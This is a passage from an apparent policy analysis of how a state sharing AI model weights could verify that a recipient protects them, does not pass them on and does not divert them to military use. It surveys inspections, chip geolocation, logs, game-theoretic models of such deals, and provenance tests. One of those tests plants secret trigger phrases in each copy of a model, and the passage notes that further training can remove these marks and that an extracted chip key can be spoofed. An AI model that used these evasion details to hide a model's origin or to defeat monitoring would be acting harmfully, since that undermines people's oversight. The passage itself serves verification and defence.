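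These inventories check security and, to some extent, onward transfer, but they are much less useful for checking how the recipient uses the weapons. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon had not designed its monitoring to detect use for unauthorised purposes. An inspector checking serial numbers can confirm that a missile launcher is still in storage, but not whom the army has fired at with other launchers. The checks also become less complete in wartime. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had records for only 44 percent of the specially monitored items in Israel by November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza.

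The Commerce Department's checks are closest to the case of A and B because most AI technology falls under its rules. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers rate a check "unverified" if they cannot complete it, for example because they cannot find the company or the item. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) counted 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus over two years, of which 38 were unfavourable and 94 unverified. The auditors found that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year, and that specialists search millions of records by hand for suspicious shipments.

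An officer from A visiting a hospital in B could see who enters the server room, whether the locks work and whether the hospital has installed the promised security software. This would reasonably test B's duty to protect the weights. However, the officer could not see a copy in another building and would learn how the model is used mainly by asking. End-use visits are already routine for goods, so A could begin them for AI without devising a new method.

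### Declarations of staff, budgets and data centres

B could also declare its data centres, the engineers who have seen A's methods, and its spending on military AI. These declarations would mostly help A check programme conditions, such as a spending ceiling or separate laboratories. The list of engineers could also help A trace an onward transfer if one of them later turned up at a laboratory in C.

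A false declaration can still be useful because it commits a state to details that inspectors can check. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that a large purchase of barite, a dense mineral, was to shield hospital radiation therapy rooms. Baker notes that the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA included this discrepancy in a report that concluded Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. A could similarly compare B's declared chips with the manufacturers' sales records, and its declared data centres with their electricity use. Engineers are harder to check, but they publish papers and answer job advertisements, and some will talk to former colleagues at A's companies.

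States already declare nuclear sites, but the most detailed scheme for AI is still a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. States would find existing chips through mandatory reports, supply chain records, intelligence and inspections of suspicious sites.

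That limit is meant to stop large training runs, which need thousands of chips. A promise about weights is harder to check by counting chips, because a single eight-chip server can run many strong models. B's army could therefore use the shared model on too few machines to be worth declaring under the draft treaty.

### Checking where the chips are

A chip can help report its own location. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. The server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Replies to several servers narrow down the area.

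The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because a cheap computer in B could then respond in place of the chip after it has moved to C. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this the main security problem and think that chips probably need better protection against tampering. Alternatively, states could immediately start sending inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras.

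Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). According to BIS, the defendants allegedly routed $2.5 billion of servers through companies in Southeast Asia. By July the bill was expected to be part of the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In December the House included it in its version of the defence bill, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days (relayed by AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch,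 Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

Under the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), the exporter could satisfy the requirement with periodic site visits, certificates from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips, or signals between the chip and a trusted server, so the chips would not necessarily have to report their location. The committee's 2026 version kept similar options and left the choice to the Commerce Department, which would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so the company under inspection could move anything incriminating to another site before the inspector arrived. This criticism is fair, and nuclear inspectors discovered the same problem long ago.

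The Semiconductor Industry Association has publicly questioned whether the signals are practical, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

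Location checks would be useful to A if B had promised to limit its army's chips or to run the model only in certain data centres. They would not show what a chip in the right place was doing, or detect weights that C runs on its own chips.

### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, read serial numbers and see which cables connect the chips, but they have more trouble finding out what the chips compute. A chip's power consumption offers some clues, but Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could disguise its work from such measurements. They suggest that temporary access to the code would make the measurements more useful, since inspectors could learn how each kind of work appears in them.

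They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model that answers questions sends out only text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to anything outside it. The group could then serve users but not efficiently join a large training run. This would help A check a promise not to train the shared model further, and it needs only small changes to existing equipment.

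A slow connection also protects the weights. Suppose the model is a one-terabyte file and B's data centre has 1,000 people using it at once. If each receives 200 bytes of text a second, which is faster than anyone can read, the centre needs to send out 0.2 megabytes a second. If the connection is limited to that speed, a thief would need 58 days to send out the whole file, even if nobody else used the connection. An inspector can test the limit in an afternoon. The thief could still carry a drive out of the building, so the inspector would have to check the doors and staff searches too.

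A secure processor beside each chip could also record or restrict what the chip does. Opening the processor would destroy it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but they warned that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research before use. Physical inspection could begin much sooner if B allowed it.

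### Checking a computation without taking the weights

A might want to check that B's data centre is running the approved model and answering only permitted questions. B would refuse to let A read everything, because that would reveal its patients' questions and the weights of models it had improved. A already has the original weights, so B is mainly worried about revealing what it has added.

Engineers have proposed a way for A to check a sample of the work without taking any of this home, but no states have used it with each other. It would work roughly as follows.

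1. B records a hash of the approved weights. The hash identifies the file without revealing it.
2. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre-optic cable sends a copy of every answer to a small computer that A controls inside the building. This computer calculates a hash of each answer and sends only the hashes to A. B inspects these messages before they leave, so the computer cannot smuggle out the answers themselves.
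3. B stores the question behind each answer for an agreed time. A chooses some of the hashes at random and asks B to account for them.
4. B brings the chosen questions and the weights to a sealed room, where each side has its own computer. The computers confirm that the weights match the recorded hash, put each question to the model again and check that the new answer has the same hash as the old one. A's computer also examines whether the question was of a forbidden kind.
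5. Only a verdict leaves the room, and B can read it first.

If B had used a different model, the answers would not match. If B's army had asked for a list of targets, A's computer would detect the question whenever A chose that answer. Someone would still have to write a definition of military use that the computer could apply.

A doesn't need to check many answers. If 1 percent of them break the rules, the chance that 300 random checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if 300 checks find nothing wrong, A can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the answers break the rules. In general, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks, however large the data centre is, so 10,000 clean checks would lower it to 0.03 percent. But if the centre gives ten million answers a day, that is still 3,000 answers.

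Repeating the work has practical obstacles. Chips do not always round numbers in the same way, so an honest repetition can produce a slightly different answer with a completely different hash, and B would have to set up its system to avoid this. Repeating part of a training run is harder because thousands of chips work on it together, and A might have to stop the whole centre to repeat one stretch. Scher and Thiergart discuss the related idea of repeating some declared work in a separate data centre that both sides trust, but they call such a centre "a tall order". The sealed room partly avoids the need for shared trust because each side needs to trust only its own computer.

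Some Nvidia chips already have a simpler feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run only code that both have approved while hiding each party's data from the other. A could use it to test the model B is running without seeing its weights. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-equipped state.

### Access logs and a register of copies

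A and B could keep a register of every authorised copy of the weights. It would record where each copy is, who is responsible for it, which machines hold it and when B deletes it. Finding the weights on an unlisted machine would be enough for an inspector to establish that B had broken the rules, however they got there. The register is the nearest equivalent to a declared stock of uranium, except that unlisted copies could exist even if every entry were correct.

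Access logs show who opened the file, when, and how much data they moved. They provide a direct test of the duty to protect, since an alarm should go off if, for example, an employee reads the whole file at three in the morning. They can also reveal an onward transfer if the contractor sends the file through a system that keeps logs. If B records users' questions, A can also check for military use, though the questions would reveal much more about B's hospitals and grid.

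B could alter its logs before showing them to A. One common safeguard is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If B sends A the latest hash each evening, B cannot rewrite last month's log without A noticing. B could still leave something out on the day it happens, or make a copy on a machine that keeps no logs.

Companies routinely keep such logs for their own security, so the technology already works. It would be new for a recipient state to open them to a supplier. A could start with logs of access to the weights, which reveal little about patients, and ask to see users' questions only when it has a specific reason for suspicion.

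### Tracing a copy to its source

Suppose a new model that is suspiciously good at finding faults in grid software appears in C. A would want to know whether it was derived from the shared model and, if so, from whose copy.

A can prepare for the second question by putting a different mark in each recipient's copy before the transfer. For example, it could train B's copy to give an odd reply to a secret phrase that no ordinary user would type, and use a different phrase for each other recipient. If the model in C gives the odd reply to B's phrase, it probably came from B's copy. Researchers have demonstrated such marks on openly available models. A thief who suspects a mark may be able to remove it with further training, and a mark cannot show whether B sold the copy or lost it.

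A fingerprint is a pattern that a model already has, so A does not need to plant one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that A could apply using only the suspect model's answers.

1. A collects a large number of ordinary text fragments, each of which stops in the middle of a sentence.
2. It asks both its own model and the suspect to supply the next word, and calculates how often they agree. Suppose they agree on 60 percent of the fragments.
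3. Any two good models will often agree, because some continuations are obvious. A therefore compares the suspect with several models that it knows to be unrelated. Suppose the closest of these agrees with the suspect on 45 percent.
4. A statistical test shows whether the gap between 60 and 45 percent is larger than chance would explain, with an allowance for the number of comparisons. If the suspect agrees with A's model significantly more than with every unrelated model, A concludes that it is a descendant.

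The researchers tried this on more than 600 public models. Of the models that the test identified as descendants, 90 to 95 percent really were, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true descendants. These are good results for a test done without access to the weights. But the models had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest models have, and most of their developers were not trying to hide the models' origins, whereas C would be.

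A can do better if it can examine the suspect model's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that relies on training starting from random numbers. A model's internal units could be in almost any order without changing its answers, but two models with a common origin usually keep matching units in the same places. The test measures how well the units match, then shuffles one model's units many times and measures again. If the models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than a shuffled one, and the chance of it beating 999 random shuffles is 1 in 1,000. The researchers applied such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. An inspector in B could use this method on a model that B said it had trained from scratch, but C is unlikely to let A's inspectors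 in.

Both tests are much better suited to detecting onward transfer than diversion, because B's army can misuse an authorised copy without making a new model. They also require a suspect model that A can query, so A cannot use them if C keeps the model on a secret network.

### Security audits

An audit compares B's protection with the standard that B promised to meet, such as one of RAND's levels. Auditors read the server settings, check that administrators really need two people to approve access, and see whether contractors follow the same rules. They can also hire specialists to attack the system and report how far they get. An audit fits B's promise more closely than any other check A could make, because B promised to take certain measures and auditors can see whether it has.

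Companies have bought audits of this kind for decades, and the yearly storage checks under Golden Sentry are a military version. AI may make such audits cheaper. A model that can break into a well-built test network for about $50 could also test B's hospital networks every week and identify faults for B to repair. B would want to run the tests itself or have a neutral firm run them, because A's spies could use a list of B's weaknesses.

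A security audit provides little evidence of whether a recipient is keeping its promises not to pass the model on or use it for military purposes. A contractor with excellent security can still sell a copy to C, and an army can keep the model secure while using it to choose targets.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

People can reveal things that no machine records. An engineer may know that the army borrowed the model over a weekend, or that a colleague has taken A's data recipe to a new employer in C. For training methods and know-how, asking people may be the only check that works.

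Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for many kinds of AI agreement, and note that both have strong precedents. Under Additional Protocols, the IAEA has wide authority to interview workers in a state's nuclear programme. A and B could agree that A's inspectors may speak to any engineer with access to the model, without a manager in the room. B would also have to protect whistleblowers. Frits Veerman's warnings about A. Q. Khan show that whistleblowing is of little use when the only people available to receive a report would rather ignore it, so engineers in B should be able to contact a joint office of both governments.

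Outsiders find some violations too. Of the 158 incidents in the Pentagon's tracker, news reports or social media revealed 12, the foreign governments themselves reported 15, and intelligence channels revealed 2. A photograph may show a missile in the wrong hands, but the misuse of a model is much less visible, so journalists would probably find fewer cases of it.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and track chip purchases. Intelligence gathering is the only method here that works in C, where A has no right to inspect anything. Agencies may also obtain the suspect model needed for a fingerprint test. Nuclear inspectors depend on the same kind of help, although no treaty obliges the agencies to provide it. A may be unable to show B its evidence without exposing a source.

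### How well the methods cover each promise

The table rates each method by how much A could learn from it about the shared weights if B allowed it. The ratings are rough judgements. The duty to protect is the best covered, because several of the methods that test it well are already in use for other purposes. Onward transfer is fairly easy to establish once a copy turns up, but hard to detect before then. Methods in use today barely cover diversion. The one method that tests it well, repeating a sample of the model's work, is still a proposal and applies only to data centres that B has opened to A. If the shared knowledge were methods and know-how rather than weights, nearly every rating would be lower, and A would depend mostly on people to check compliance.

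| Method | Onward transfer | Diversion | Duty to protect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use visits | Weak | Weak | Good | In use for arms and dual-use goods |
| Declarations | Weak | Partial, mainly for programme conditions | Weak | In use for nuclear material, proposed for AI |
| Chip location checks | Weak | Weak | None | Location signals proposed, in a bill before Congress |
| Data centre inspections | Weak | Partial | Good | Physical visits possible now, technical tools mostly proposed |
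| Repeating sampled computations | Weak | Good in monitored centres | Weak | Proposed |
| Access logs and register of copies | Partial | Partial if B logs questions | Good | In use inside companies, proposed between states |
| Marks and fingerprints | Good once A finds a copy | None | Partial, after a theft | Demonstrated on public models |
| Security audits | None | None | Good | In use inside companies |
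| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Partial | Partial | Partial | In use for nuclear agreements |

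## What checks miss and what they reveal

Neither an alarm nor a clean result proves whether B has kept a promise. How much A learns from either depends on how often the method makes mistakes and how common violations are.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose A's inspectors make 1,000 checks across all the holders of its knowledge, and 50 of these involve real violations. Their method catches 60 percent of violations but wrongly flags 10 percent of honest cases. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for an AI agreement.

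| | Real violations | Honest cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No alarm | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 alarms, or 24 percent, are right, because there are 19 honest cases for every violation. An alarm raises the chance of a violation from 5 percent to 24 percent, which justifies a closer look but not a penalty. If A punished every alarm, it would punish about three honest holders for each guilty one. A clean result lowers the chance to 2.3 percent, but 20 violators still pass the check.

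A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of those of the first. Suppose the inspectors follow up the 125 alarms with another method that has the same error rates. It flags 18 of the 30 violators and about 10 of the 95 honest holders, so about 65 percent of the holders flagged by both checks are violators. But A catches only 18 of the 50 violators this way. If A instead gave everyone both checks and acted on either alarm, it would catch 42 violators but also flag about 180 honest holders, so only 19 percent of those flagged would be violators.

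More checks can reduce both kinds of error. If A makes five independent checks on each case and acts only when at least three raise an alarm, it catches 34 of the 50 violators and flags about 8 of the 950 honest holders. About 81 percent of its accusations are then correct.

Independence is hard to achieve, however. If both methods rely on logs from the same hospital server, one faulty clock could cause false alarms in both. Suppose the second method wrongly flags half of the honest cases that the first one flagged. Only 27 percent of the cases flagged by both would then be real violations, hardly better than after one check. A may gain more by choosing carefully which cases to check, as American officials try to do with their watch list of arms buyers. If one in five of the chosen cases is a violation, 60 percent of the first method's alarms will be correct.

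A also has to find out what caused an alarm. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* points out that a hash mismatch doesn't show whether the operator cheated, a stray particle changed a bit in memory, or the checking software made a mistake. The agreement will soon collapse if A treats every mismatch as cheating, but a cheat can always blame the machine if A accepts every excuse. Cankaya suggests that both sides test the system in advance to learn its typical false alarms, and agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

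Engineers can remove some of the excuses, such as differences in how chips round numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that an inspector who knows certain technical factors, which the paper lists, can exactly reproduce a model's answers with current software for running models. Electricity readings are harder to interpret. An inspector could run B's declared work on A's machines and compare the power used, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that the energy per operation also depends on the chip, its firmware and its cooling.

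### Where C's model came from

If a company in C releases a model that finds grid faults as well as the shared one, there are five likely explanations. The last column of the table gives rough judgements because nobody has counted such cases.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Could A get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Onward transfer | B's mark in C's model, with payments, messages or a witness | The mark often, if A can question the model; the rest seldom |
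| Theft | The same mark, with traces of a break-in | Sometimes, if B keeps good logs and shares them |
| Distillation | The shared model's habits in C's answers, with suspicious traffic in the server's logs | Fairly often, unless C hides it well |
| Publication | A dated paper or file containing the method | Usually |
| Independent discovery | Dated records of C's own research | Almost never, since C need not show them |

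If C's model is a copy of the weights or derived from them, A can rule out coincidence with some confidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses the random order of the training examples, because later examples leave stronger traces in a model than earlier ones. A knows the order, and an unrelated model could match it only by chance, so A can set the risk of a false accusation in advance.

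*TokenPrint* (2026) finds that a model's output can point to its family but can't reliably establish its exact origin. *Stemma* (2026) offers another test, but assumes that the suspect model's developers have not adapted it to evade detection. A company in C that had bought stolen weights would probably try to do so.

The evidence on distillation has improved quickly. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a suspect model and an earlier version of it predict the answers of several possible teachers. The likely teacher is the one whose answers have become much more predictable. When there was a single teacher, the method identified it almost perfectly. But C is unlikely to give A an earlier version, and without one the same measure never picked the right teacher for two of the three used in controlled tests.

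*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only text. It replaces each word of an answer with its part of speech, counts the resulting patterns, and looks for a teacher model whose patterns are unusually close. The test identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all 12 public models tested, which were descendants of models distilled from R1. Most had gone through further training without any more of R1's answers. But Jang, Kim and colleagues warn that "no verdict" does not rule out distillation, and that successive releases of one model may be too alike to separate. All copies of the shared model also answer in much the same way, so the test could not show whether C's company had used B's service, A's service or a stolen copy.

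That question can be answered from server logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains how the company traced three suspected distillation campaigns. It compared internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, and matched some details to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If B ran the service, B would hold these logs and would have a reason to hide them if it had knowingly allowed the traffic.

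No test of C's model can distinguish a sale from a theft, so A would need evidence from inside B. A skilled thief may leave no evidence of the theft, so an honest B could look guilty. The agreement could reduce this problem by requiring B to keep complete logs and open them to a joint panel if a marked copy appears abroad. A could then treat missing logs as a breach without having to prove a sale.

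For a training method, A has even less evidence. C may have used the method without leaving a trace in the finished model, so A would depend on a witness or an intercepted message. Without one, A should assume that C may have discovered the method independently, especially if several laboratories were working on the same problem.

### Why states refuse inspection

More access would give A better evidence, but B may have honest reasons to refuse it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem as bargaining between two states. Applied to A and B, their argument is as follows.

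1. A will not rely on an agreement unless it has a good enough chance of detecting a violation.
2. A's satellites, spies and public sources do not give it that chance, so it needs access that only B can grant.
3. The access also shows A things that would help it in a conflict with B, because B keeps other secrets in the same places.
4. A cannot convince B that it will never use what it learns.
5. B therefore limits the access it allows. If the limit is below what A needs, the two cannot reach an agreement that satisfies both.

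In practice, A might still sign an agreement and live with the doubt.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat and even if detection was imperfect. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so rarely limit their weapons.

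Their clearest case is Iraq after the Gulf War. To confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. A could make the same mistake by treating B's refusal to open a site as proof of a violation.

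Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They did not agree to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen.

The United States and the Soviet Union later found a way to limit what inspections revealed. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower inspections. At one Soviet plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

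These cases fit the theory well, though other explanations may also matter. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on AI verification, draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of how domestic politics shapes what counts as adequate checking. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics is so difficult mainly because inspections that would satisfy hawks on one side would reveal too much for the other side to accept.

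### How better checks can make agreement harder

Daley argues that these problems reinforce one another, so improving one part of verification can make another worse. The article's example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, but something similar could happen to A and B.

Suppose A gets better software for analysing B's access logs. A can now detect unusual copying more reliably, but it can also tell from the same logs when B's hospitals are short of staff and when B's grid operator is dealing with an emergency. B notices and sends fewer logs. It also worries about what future software could extract from the logs A has already stored. A is now less certain about copying than it was before it got the software, and critics in its parliament use that uncertainty to demand access to more sites, which makes B even more afraid of spying.

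This is plausible, but Daley gives no historical case of the whole cycle. The missile treaty shows that a better sensor can also make agreement easier if it collects less. The danger is greatest when A improves its analysis without limiting what it receives. Daley therefore wants B to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, but concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

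### Inspections that answer only yes or no

Some researchers try to remove the dilemma's third premise by designing checks that reveal only whether a state is complying. Physicists have worked on such checks for nuclear warheads, where an inspector wants to confirm that an object is genuine without learning its design. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates one method.

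1. The owner uses a neutron beam to load detectors with the negative image of a genuine item. The inspector is not present.
2. The inspector decides at random which detectors go behind a trusted reference item and which behind the item under inspection.
3. The beam passes through each item and adds its positive image. If the item is genuine, the two images add up to a flat one, which reveals nothing about the design.
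4. A fake leaves visible differences. If the owner prepares a false negative to match a fake, the random choice will put it behind the wrong item about half the time when there are two items. Repeating the test makes it steadily harder to escape.

The researchers used aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. They detected three of four altered arrangements clearly and the fourth with less confidence. Ten years later, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) described a device built from about 500 simple electrical parts, which inspectors could examine for hidden functions far more easily than a computer chip. The device displayed only neutron counts and clearly distinguished enriched from depleted uranium, though the test objects were again simple. According to the paper, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling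 of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another.

AI checks of this kind are less mature. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify the network equipment for the sealed-room check of a data centre's work. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not built one yet.

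*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tests a working prototype in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, which makes it practically impossible to copy out a model's weights. In a trial on 21 public codebases, the system judged whether the code matched a research paper, and it always found no match when Rowstron supplied the wrong paper. However, swapping the paper also changed 18 of its verdicts on the code's completeness, quality and cryptography, although the code was the same. Rowstron only simulated the secure hardware, and the auditor sent what it read to an outside company's model.

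A limit on the number of bits also doesn't limit how valuable each bit is. If A can ask whether a specific substation still has a certain fault, one "true" could be more useful to A's army than a thousand pages of hospital logs. A and B would therefore have to agree on which questions can be asked, as well as how many.

Another cryptographic method, the zero-knowledge proof, can prove a mathematical statement without revealing anything else. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, say that such proofs still require too much computing for most uses in AI. They are also best suited to exact statements, such as which program ran. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines claims that need an outside judgement or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion. There are known limits on how quickly anyone can check such claims. A claim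 about whether a question on grid software is military is probably of this kind.

A method that reveals only yes or no protects B's secrets only if it is also accurate. A hospital that wrongly receives a "no" can clear itself only by showing A more information, so an error-prone check will expose many honest holders. In the earlier example, 95 of them would have to open their records.

### Whether the problem is milder for a recipient

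Coe and Vaynman wrote about states that may fight or arm against each other, whereas A and B are partners. B has accepted conditions in return for a model it wants, and it can treat some loss of privacy as one of them, as buyers of American weapons do when they admit inspectors.

How much an inspection reveals also depends on where B keeps the model. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening at civilian sites, citing the nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. A's inspectors could check a hospital's server room without learning much about B's defences. The patient records there need protection, but they would not help A's army.

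Checks on the grid are more sensitive, because an inspector who sees what the operator asked the model may learn which faults B has not repaired. Checks on the army are harder still. To rule out diversion, A would need to look inside military networks that hold many unrelated secrets, and it could not easily tell permitted work from forbidden work there. Daley describes a similar difficulty with biological weapons, citing research by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons, and the building around it may contain unrelated commercial secrets.

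B is also worse off than a rival in one respect, because rivals under a treaty usually inspect each other, while A's inspectors would visit B without B learning anything about A. If A's companies compete with B's, even a friendly inspection could cost B money. B might reasonably ask for neutral inspectors who report only whether it is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle avoid the dilemma, but only if A trusts the inspectors to report violations and B trusts them to keep A's spies out.

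The dilemma is therefore mild for the duty to protect, and more severe for onward transfer when A wants to trace people and payments. For diversion by the army, it may be almost as severe as it is between rivals. A could inspect the hospitals itself and let a neutral body inspect the grid. For military networks, A would probably have to rely on B's declarations and its own intelligence, and it should decide before the transfer whether that is enough.

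## Why a recipient keeps or breaks its promises

Inspections restrain B only if B expects to lose something when A catches a violation. No court can force a government to give up an advantage in AI, so keeping the agreement has to be worth more to B than breaking it, and this has to stay true for years. B likewise worries that A could accept its promises and then stop sharing.

### A deal that enforces itself

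Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask when two rival states would keep such a deal without anyone to enforce it. This is a preliminary draft, and they do not appear to have published a later version. In their model, a leader and a laggard accumulate AI discoveries, and each period runs as follows.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident with a new system, that harms both states.
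3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew may turn out to be decisive. The state that makes it then receives a prize in every later period, the other state bears a loss in every later period, and the race is over.
4. Otherwise, the leader may give the laggard some of the discoveries that the laggard lacks. These carry no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested them.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and both states resume racing, though a laggard that is too far behind may give up. The leader gains because it is sure to win and suffers fewer failures. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research.

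The paper works through an example with these values.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now | 0.95 |
| Discovery chance | Chance that a period of research produces a discovery | 0.4 |
| Decisive chance | Chance that a new discovery at the frontier wins the race | 0.1 |
| Expected failure cost | Chance of a failure times the harm it does to each state | 0.25 |
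| Value of a basic advance | Benefit per period of one discovery, split equally if both states have it | 0.9 |
| Prize | Winner's benefit per period | 1 |
| Loss | Loser's cost per period | 4 |

If the laggard is two discoveries behind, both states keep the deal. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race because its chance of winning is good enough. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing.

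A discovery that the leader already has would bring the laggard 0.45 in every later period, which is worth 8.55 today after discounting. A period of research gives the laggard a 40 percent chance of making that discovery, which is worth 3.42, while effort and expected failures reduce its payoff by only 1.25. Without a deal, the laggard would therefore keep racing however far behind it was. The leader has an equally large temptation to withhold a discovery, because sharing it means giving up 0.45 a period. The leader shares mainly because it fears losing the race, since winning is worth 5 more than losing in every later period. That fear is strong enough to make it share at a gap of two but not at three.

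If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the deal never holds. The laggard would accept it whatever the gap between them, but the leader has too little to fear from losing, so it keeps its discoveries to itself. High stakes can therefore make a deal possible.

Stafford and Trager call this middle range the Goldilocks effect. It appears when basic advances are fairly valuable. When basic advances are worth less, a large gap is enough to avoid a race, either because the laggard gives up or because the leader shares to prevent the laggard's failures. When they are worth too much, no gap prevents a race. These results are hard to apply because nobody knows whether a year's lead in AI is a gap of one or of three. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure the gap, but suggest that the leader could hand over everything it had discovered up to a certain date.

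### Secret research and payments in cash

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also try a version in which the laggard can do research in secret. The laggard gets no benefit from a secret discovery until it uses it openly, and a failure would reveal the secret research. But if its research goes badly, it still receives the leader's older discoveries, so it never falls further behind. For some parameter values, the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, would never agree to share. For others, the laggard keeps the deal without inspections, for instance when the decisive discovery is probably far off or when failures are likely or damaging.

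In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, and the leader promises to hand over one at fixed intervals. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating. Such a deal can still be worth making, but it may collapse even though neither side broke it.

Secrecy looks more damaging in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can race or wait for safety research to catch up. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and if the danger is great enough, they can hold back without a contract. But if a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.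 For A and B, the results suggest that early news of B's projects matters more than a full account later.

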